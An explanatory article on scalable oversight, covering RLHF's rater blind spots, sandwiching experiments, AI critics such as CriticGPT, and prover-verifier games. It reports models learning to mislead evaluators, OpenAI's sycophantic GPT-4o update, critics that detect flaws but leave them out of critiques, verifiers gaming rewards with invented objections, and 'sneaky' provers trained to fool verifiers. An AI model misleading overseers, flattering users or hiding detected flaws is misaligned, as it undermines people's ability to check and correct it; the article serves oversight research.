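# Scalable oversight with AI systems that critique, explain and select other systems' outputs

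## What is scalable oversight, and what do critics, explainers and selectors do in it?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work is too hard, too long or too plentiful for people to check without help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervision, "in the form of labels, reward signals, or critiques", that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The overseer is usually a person, though the definition in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also covers other weak evaluators, and some experiments use a smaller language model as the overseer. Most proposals use other AI systems to help check the work. One system might criticise it, another might explain it in a form that can be checked, and another might choose among several attempts.

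### Training on human ratings, and what raters miss

Developers already use human feedback to supervise chat models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters mark the better of two outputs for the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model typically gives each output a score r, fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is 2 higher. Reinforcement learning then shifts the generator, the model that writes the outputs, towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to rate everything that training produces.

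An output's true quality, people's ratings of it and the reward model's predictions of those ratings are three different things, and the generator is trained only on the predictions. If raters overlook some kind of flaw, the training doesn't penalise it, and the generator can even gain reward by making the flaw harder to see.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a small example of this with a shopping chatbot that could read a table of product features the customer couldn't see. During training, a larger language model played the customers and rated each conversation before finding out whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots. Those who used this one rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, but 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the product did what they needed. Average utility was −0.16,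 on a scale where buying nothing counts as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. A second chatbot, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, got nearly the same first rating, 3.69, but its later rating was 3.71 and its average utility was 0.43.

The effect sizes reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* are not safe to rely on. In that paper, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long text. After RLHF with a general-purpose reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 47% to 70%. In the paper's programming task, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and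 found that the training setup had cut the texts so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The reward model never received the text. When they fixed these problems, with a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With the same newer model and the texts still missing, it stayed close to chance. They re-ran only one of the three setups, without human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiments still show that a reward model cannot reward correctness without access to the evidence.

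The problem has also occurred in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

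AI helpers that point out flaws can address only some of the problems with ratings. Pointing out a flaw doesn't help when raters have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often the case, especially on questions of value. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

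### The roles, on one small patch

Suppose a bug in an online shop lets customers apply the same discount code twice to one order, and a developer asks for a patch. The **generator** (called the proposer or prover in some papers) writes three candidates. Patch A refuses a code if it matches the one entered just before. Patch B stores a list of used codes with each order and refuses any code on the list. Patch C also keeps a list, but in a variable that all orders share.

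A **verifier** is a model or program that accepts, rejects or scores an output for correctness. Here the verifier is the shop's test suite, plus a new test that enters the same code twice in a row. All three patches pass.

The **critic** writes descriptions of the flaws it finds. On patch A it writes that a customer who enters SAVE10, then FREESHIP, then SAVE10 again still gets the discount twice. On patch C it writes that once anyone has used SAVE10, no other customer can. On patch B it wrongly reports a crash when the order is empty. The **explainer** turns patch B into a few short claims, each tied to particular lines: the patch loads the order's list, compares the new discount code with it, applies the discount, and saves the longer list.

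The **judge**, who may be a person or another model, gives the verdict after seeing all this. Here the developer tries the three-code sequence on A, places two orders under C, submits an empty order to B, and rules that B is right and the others are wrong. In a debate, the judge would instead hear AI systems argue for and against an answer.

The **selector** is the rule or model that picks one candidate or declines to pick. With only the test results, it would face a three-way tie and might well ship C. With the judge's verdicts, it ships B. If the generator had written only A and C, a selector that must always return its top-scoring candidate would ship a broken patch. Picking the highest scorer of several candidates, known as best-of-n, can raise average quality without limiting the chance that the chosen candidate does harm.

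The developer can act on the judge's verdict by merging patch B, or the verdict can be used as a training signal so that the generator writes more patches like B and fewer like A and C. Much of the research is about the training signal, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, whereas in deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If the judge wrongly approves patch C once, the shop has a short-lived problem, but if the judge approves such patches throughout training, the generator learns to write them routinely.

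A protocol in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) shows how the training use can work without a judge reading everything. An inexpensive auditor acts as a critic and flags suspect answers. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged one with some probability ρ. If the generator abstains, that outcome gets its own score and skips the judge. Each unflagged answer that the judge reviews counts 1/ρ times in the reward, so at ρ = 0.05 it counts twenty times. On average, this gives the same reward as if the judge had reviewed every answer, though a small ρ makes the estimate noisy. The weighting corrects for the answers the judge skipped but not for the judge's own errors, and the paper's stated target is value "as measured by the judge".

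Real systems mix these parts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that Seed1.5 Thinking, a reasoning model, got its rewards from verifiers on tasks with checkable answers and from a learned reward model on open-ended ones. It warns that such mixtures widen coverage only if their components fail in different ways.

### Is checking easier than producing?

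All these designs assume that checking an output is often easier than producing it. Patch A is close to the ideal case because the developer only had to type in three codes and look at the total, without writing a correct patch or even finding the bug.

Patch B may have a flaw that the judge missed. Suppose it loads the list of used codes at the start and saves it at the end, and the shop's other 40,000 lines of software allow two requests for the same order to run at once. A customer who submits SAVE10 from two browser windows at the same moment then gets both discounts. Nothing in the patch looks wrong, the tests pass, the critic raised only a false alarm, and the explainer described each line correctly. To catch the flaw, the judge would have to know how the rest of the program calls this function, which is roughly what it takes to write a correct patch. In this case, the verdict above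 was mistaken even though every role had more or less done its job.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, such as producing a proof that experts can confirm. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still judge some of them well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they think AI alignment research is full of them. They add that training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Breaking a hard judgement into parts helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and they consider it an open question whether people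 can do so in alignment research.

Measurements suggest that the difficulty of checking depends heavily on the task:

- In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments.
- *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites an evaluation in which model judges scored below 55% accuracy and did worst at verifying evidence.
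- *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) is more encouraging. On multiple-choice exam questions, a same-sized model from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one did. On open-ended trivia the stronger checker had a real advantage, presumably because it knew facts that the generator did not.

Whether checking an output is easier than producing it therefore has to be established for each task. A good critique can make checking the easier task by letting the reviewer run a single test instead of searching the whole program for errors.

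### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are hard to test because if the overseers cannot tell whether the work is right, neither can the people studying them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or written materials, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts grade the result only after that. The researchers then revise the method and repeat, hoping to find one that works on the first attempt when no expert is available.

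The 2022 experiment was a relaxed version. Participants could chat with the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and allowed only five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

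| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They did this by cross-examining the model, for example by asking for a quotation they could look up in the story, or by asking about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and resetting the chat between questions.

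Bowman and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons for caution about their results. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would, and the researchers dropped one person from each group of five for doing too well unaided. On the MMLU questions where the group vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, the answers were right 81% of the time. This is probably the most important figure for oversight, because people supervising stronger systems need to know when they can trust the result, and participants using this method did not.

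The model is long out of date, but Bowkis and colleagues still recommend the same design, testing on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. It works only when there are experts who are better than the model.

### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed arranging these roles into an "open agency" that could take on large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts it with a single powerful agent that has its own goals, plans internally and carries out its plans. In an open agency, people prompt diverse generative models with goals, and the models routinely generate diverse plans. Diverse critics help people choose among the plans, most of which people discard. Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within budgets and schedules, while feedback from independent monitors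 informs revisions.

Drexler stresses that this describes roles and relationships, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. It therefore matters a lot that the systems are "diverse" and "independent", because a critic that shares the generator's blind spots, or colludes with it, adds little.

In the shop, an open agency would release patch B to a small fraction of orders while a monitor watched the discount totals. Sooner or later, an order with two discounts would show the developer the flaw that every reviewer had missed. Incremental action can thus catch flaws that checking misses, at least where the first failure is small and visible. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks such a safe feedback loop: an overly optimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone noticed the error.

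One commenter under Drexler's post objected that generating many proposals and selecting one cannot provide much of the value. Even if people could read four billion proposals, choosing one would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, about what they want, while a serious proposal runs to kilobytes. Generating the same four billion proposals two at a time and having people say which of each pair is better would convey about two billion bits. The commenter would therefore emphasize feedback and revision.

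The arithmetic is right, and a choice among fewer options conveys even less information. Picking one of three patches conveys under 1.6 bits, or 2 bits if the selector can also reject all three. The critic's sentence about SAVE10 and FREESHIP contains far more that a generator could use. The objection seems strong as a point about quality, since a selected plan contains only what a generator proposed. It is weaker against selection as a safeguard, where the decision that matters may be only whether to release, which is a single bit, and the difficulty is making that decision correctly.

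## How is an AI critic trained, and how reliable are its criticisms?

Research on AI critics draws heavily on two OpenAI experiments. In 2022 researchers there trained critics to imitate critiques that people had written, and in 2024 they rewarded a critic for critiques that people rated highly. Since 2025 several groups have instead rewarded critics for being right, on tasks where correctness can be checked without relying on a rater's impression.

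### Imitating human critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, by imitating summaries that labellers had written. Labellers then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and later judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. One model learned all these tasks together, so the critic had whatever information the summariser had. In one example, the summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game.

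The researchers then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of longer passages. Some worked unaided, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summaries, unaided labellers found at least one flaw in 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while labellers who saw critiques found at least one flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. RLHF using ratings like those from the unaided labellers would have rewarded flaws that the critiques exposed.

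To check whether labellers were accepting false criticisms because the model suggested them, the researchers had some labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

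The planted flaws are the paper's best evidence because the right answer was known. But even with help, labellers missed more than half of them. The task was also easy enough for people to do in about ten minutes, and human critiques were helpful more often than the model's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about work that people cannot evaluate unaided.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

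Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model, by measuring how good an answer each ability leads to:

- **Producing:** the model writes one answer.
- **Recognising:** the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one to which it assigns the lower probability of containing a flaw.
- **Stating:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how severe the criticisms are, counting invalid ones as least severe, and the researchers keep the answer that comes off better.

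If recognising flaws leads to better answers than stating them, the model has information that its critiques leave out. In the online shop, a model might assign a 95% probability that patch C is broken but write only a complaint about a variable name. The developer, who sees only the critique, merges the patch. Showing the developer the 95% would help a little, but the number alone doesn't tell them what to check. This gap matters for safety because people can oversee a system through its critic only as far as the critic describes the flaws it detects.

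On summaries, models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Recognising also worked better on a logic puzzle in which the model had to make every clause of a formula true, but stating worked better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the gap on summaries may arise because the model can recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller makes more mistakes, without having found one.

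### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that reviews code. People find it hard to compare critiques when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so most of the training data contained bugs that the researchers had paid people to insert. The training went as follows:

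1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted a subtle bug. They described it as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractors rated each one overall, and also on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, nitpicked or invented problems.
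3. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.
4. For the finished critic, the researchers added a search that generates 28 critiques of the same code. It keeps the one with the best total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage the critique comments on.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

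On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, and to human reviewers' critiques equally often. The reviewers came from the contractor pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human reviewers' more than 80% of the time, but those bugs resemble the ones CriticGPT trained on.

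CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues chart these rates without giving exact figures, and call the absolute rate of invented bugs and nitpicks "still quite high". They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless, which gives a rough idea of the scale. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers that heavily. The critic was finding errors that raters had missed, but about three quarters of the answers it flagged had no problem that serious.

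Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. By changing the bonus in the search, the researchers could raise the average number of comments per critique from two to five. They don't know which setting would produce the best training data for a code-writing model, because finding out would take a separate RLHF run for each setting.

People working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between thoroughness and false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. Contractors who started from its critique often deleted comments and sometimes added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and invented fewer problems. Contractors preferred these joint reviews to those of people working alone 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, so adding a person did not improve the overall rating.

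The most discouraging result, reported in an appendix, comes from a test in which contractors had 20 minutes to tell a correct solution to a hard programming-competition problem from an incorrect one, without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while an early version of the critic got only one attempt at finding the flaw. This is the paper's closest test to overseeing work that people cannot check, and the result suggests that a critic may need computing time comparable to the generator's.

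McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise altered code. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier can therefore miss flaws that a critic can state, so the gap Saunders and colleagues measured does not capture everything a model could detect.

### What false objections cost the reader

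Suppose a critic finds 8 of the 10 bugs in a patch, but half its objections are false. Its **recall**, the share of bugs it finds, is 80%, and its **precision**, the share of its objections that are true, is 50%.

The developer receives 16 objections with nothing to show which 8 are real. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes four hours, two of which go on bugs that don't exist. The developer must still search for the other two bugs without help. The outcome also depends on how well the developer can judge an objection:

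| Share of objections the developer judges correctly | Real bugs accepted, of 10 | False objections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% (guessing) | 4 | 4 |

A critic with 50% precision is very useful to a developer who can test each objection by typing in three discount codes. It is much less useful if the developer has to guess, because they will leave 6 bugs in place and make 4 unnecessary changes.

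Precision also depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose the same critic reviews another patch of the same length that contains only one bug, and again raises 8 false objections. On average it will raise 0.8 true objections, so its precision drops from 50% to 9%. Critics therefore look more precise in experiments where every code sample contains a bug than they would be on mostly correct code.

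*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for fabricated citations, found this problem in practice. The 13 checkers tested, 12 of them language models, wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine citations. If 20 of 1,000 citations were fabricated and a checker caught 18 of them, at the lowest rate it would also flag about 42 genuine citations, and 30% of its flags would be correct. At the highest rate it would flag about 688 genuine citations, and under 3% of its flags would be correct. Letting models look citations up helped them catch a larger share of fabrications but also increased false alarms, and most of the models flagged too many papers published after their training data ended. *HALLMARK* concludes that false alarms limit the use of these checkers more than missed fabrications do.

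### Rewarding critics for being right

CriticGPT was rewarded according to predicted human ratings, so, as with RLHF in general, a convincing but wrong objection could earn as much reward as a correct one. For mathematics problems with known answers, researchers can instead reward the critic by checking its verdict against the answer.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to judge and comment on a model's solution, which the model then revised. Rewarding the critics only when the revised answer was correct made them too cautious, and they left wrong answers unchallenged. A larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one made them too aggressive, and they led the model to change correct answers. In both cases, the critics got better at judging one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

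To fix this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on the original solution and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is also rewarded when the revised answer is correct. The verdict reward still counts, with a weight of 0.2, and a penalty keeps the critic from drifting far from what it learned in the first stage. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a critic with 7 billion parameters gave correct verdicts 85.2% of the time, against 67.6% for a critic trained by imitation. *RefCritic* (2025) likewise rewards both correct judgement and useful feedback, and also found imitation alone insufficient. By contrast, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique when a judge prefers the revised answer to the original, whether or not the critique is true.

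Rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts leaves its reasons unchecked. If a proof is wrong, a critic that rejects it for an invented error gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. Someone who revised the proof to fix the invented error would change a correct step and leave the real error in place.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this problem in their verifier, which reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the first version of the verifier earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score. If a proof was worthless (s = 0), the verifier earned full reward by scoring it 0, whatever problems it listed.

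So the researchers had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score, and it gives the analysis a quality score m. For analyses in the required format, the new reward is

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

With m = 0, an invented objection to a worthless proof now gets no reward. After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier supplied these quality figures, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain could come from false objections that the meta-verifier accepts.

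There is better evidence for the verifier's judgement of whole proofs. The finished system wrote and revised proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 of its own checks. Mathematicians graded the best proofs, giving the system 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and finding that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. The separate training was necessary because a generator that wrote and assessed a proof in one go had tended to declare it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

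Shao and colleagues also used objections to label new training proofs without people. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem several times. An analysis is upheld if most of these checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no objection is upheld, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and quality checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method relies on objections being easier to check than to find. A proof still gets full marks if the verifier misses its flaw every time, so repetition helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects.

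### When training produces false alarms

A critic of code can often support its objection with a test that a program can run. In the shop, the sequence SAVE10, FREESHIP, SAVE10 proves that patch A is broken. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to label short Python functions as correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the function fails. An invented bug earned no reward, because the function would not fail on that input.

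No finite set of tests can prove that code is correct, so a reward based on tests will sometimes reward the answer "correct" when it is false. The researchers imitated this by always giving a reward of b for "correct", even on buggy functions, and a reward of r for an input that exposed a bug. If a fraction p of the model's inputs expose the bug in a buggy function, looking for it earns p × r on average, while answering "correct" always earns b. Looking for bugs therefore earns more only if pr/b is above 1. For a model with p = 0.735, r has to be more than about 1.36 times b.

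When the ratio pr/b was too low, models usually learned to call buggy code correct, although some runs just below 1 recovered because the models got better at exposing bugs. No run above 1 collapsed this way. At a ratio of 3, however, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, so they raised false alarms on about half of them. They received no reward for calling those functions buggy, but the habit of giving that verdict, which was well rewarded on buggy code, had spread to correct code. This had not happened at a ratio of 2.

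The models were small, and the researchers chose the reward values to expose the effect, so the thresholds won't carry over to other systems. But the result shows that training can produce a critic that raises many false objections even when it gets no reward for any of them.

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found a related effect in models that repair code. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters only on buggy programs and rewarded it when its repaired program passed the tests. When asked to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, the model left 30.6% unchanged before training and only 19.3% afterwards. Adding a reward for changing only the lines that needed changing raised the figure to 48.0%, even though the training still included no correct programs.

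Much stronger models also change correct programs when asked to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, left only 48.0% of the correct programs alone, and 9.3% of its outputs failed the tests. Asking a model to fix a program implies that something is wrong with it, so this result overstates how often the model would raise false alarms in a neutral review. But developers often ask for reviews this way, and they have to check each needless change.

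### An automated code reviewer in use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a code reviewer for everyday use. The reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given a short piece of code. In tests, this access led GPT-5 to find more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and training specifically for review improved the results further. Such a reviewer could have caught the flaw in patch B, which was visible only from the way the rest of the shop's software called the patched code.

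The team decided to put precision ahead of recall, on the view that developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check, and another 10 if it is false. If it would save two hours by catching a bug, it is worth making whenever its chance of being correct is above about 19%. A style comment that would save 10 minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly correct. So 50% precision can be acceptable for serious bugs but too low for trivial ones.

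For a checker used in training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite, which is to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms, because no person has to read them. That seems right as far as readers' time is concerned, but the results from Bottman and Oblomkov and from Zhan and colleagues are a reason to watch what the generator learns. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that a generator optimised too hard against an over-sensitive checker may become overly cautious.

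By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI reported these figures about its own product. The percentage is only a rough guide to precision, since an author may ignore a true comment or make a harmless change in response to a false one.

The reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code, though the reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model. In another test, however, when they reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to detect known bugs fell faster for AI-written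 code than for human-written code.

Its recall is harder to establish because the researchers tested it only on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, which left out any that nobody had noticed. It found a large share of the serious bugs in the test with a small fraction of the computing that the generator had used. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. A missed bug is harder to catch than a false objection because the review gives the developer nothing to check.

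## Can an AI system's explanation be made easy to check?

A critic looks for flaws in work that already exists. Developers can also train the generator to set out its work so that any flaw is easy to spot.

An explanation can be either an account of how the system reached its answer or an argument that helps a reader check the answer. Suppose the model in the online shop wrote patch B by adapting code it had memorised from another shop. Saying so would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the developer whether the patch works. An argument that no order can use a code twice would help the developer check the patch, even if the model came up with the argument after writing the patch. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "explainability" for the account and "legibility" for the argument, and notes that a system can have either without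 the other.

A reader can follow a clear argument and still miss an error in it. The explainer in the shop described every line of patch B correctly, but the developer missed the flaw that appears when two requests arrive at once. A legible solution therefore has to be easy to follow and also let the reader tell if it is wrong.

### How a prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues, who did the work at OpenAI, trained models for this property with a prover-verifier game, a method that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The small verifier stands in for a person overseeing a more capable system. Solutions count as checkable when two conditions hold:

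- **Completeness:** on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including a prover trained to deceive it.

Neither condition is very useful alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Real models won't meet either condition exactly, so the researchers look for a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions (a high true positive rate) and few of the wrong solutions designed to fool it (a low false positive rate).

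To find wrong solutions that fool the verifier, they use the prover itself. Its instructions give it one of two roles. In the **helpful** role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the **sneaky** role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier sees pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score correct ones above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
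2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles by reinforcement learning, on a separate set of problems.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original state.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round therefore becomes training material for the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward that worked best starts from the verifier's score for a solution and subtracts the average score of the batch, which leaves V′. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the prover's role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 in either role. With three solutions whose average score is 1, the rewards would be:

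| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The last solution earns nothing for being correct because it failed to convince the verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave the verifier's score to every solution that fitted the role and −2 to every other, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning to find errors. Even a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training under the stricter reward, whereas its performance had dropped to about chance by the last round under the reward in the table.

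### What the theorem shows and assumes

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns an idealised version of the game. The verifier first fixes how it scores solutions, and the prover then responds as well as it can. The verifier's payoff falls with each error, and helpful and sneaky solutions count equally. The prover always gets a higher payoff for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it gets a higher payoff for a more convincing one. The theorem shows that a verifier and a helpful prover are part of an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

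The core of the proof is that if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then be making an error. So a verifier that makes no errors at equilibrium gives no wrong solution a score above zero. Likewise, a helpful prover that answered some problem wrongly would gain by switching to a correct solution.

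This proof assumes that the prover can write any solution, including a correct one. It also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, which requires a verifier capable of classifying solutions perfectly. Small models and hurried people, the overseers the method is meant to help, often can't do that. The reward in the table also breaks the first rule, because a correct but unconvincing solution can earn less than a convincing mistake. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the theorem's assumptions and that training may not find the equilibrium. The theorem is a good reason to think the game has the right incentives, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a trained model.

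### Results on grade-school mathematics

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a prover first trained only to get the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained prover.

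Training with the game gave up some accuracy and kept the solutions readable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%:

| Prover | Correct answers | People judging its solutions in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lowest of the three | Reliable |
| Trained only for correct answers | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
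| Helpful prover after the game | 60% | About as reliable as before training |

The evidence on the helpful prover comes from 75 contractors, who made almost 16,000 judgements without being told whether they were right. As the rounds went on, they judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. This is the paper's most interesting result, because the prover was trained only to convince a small model, and no person rated its solutions for clarity during training.

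The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new provers to play only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. If the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of these new provers learned to fool it within 8,000 training steps once it had completed the first round. If it had a thousandth, two of the three could still fool it until round 4. These tests cover only a few kinds of attack, so they fall well short of establishing soundness as defined.

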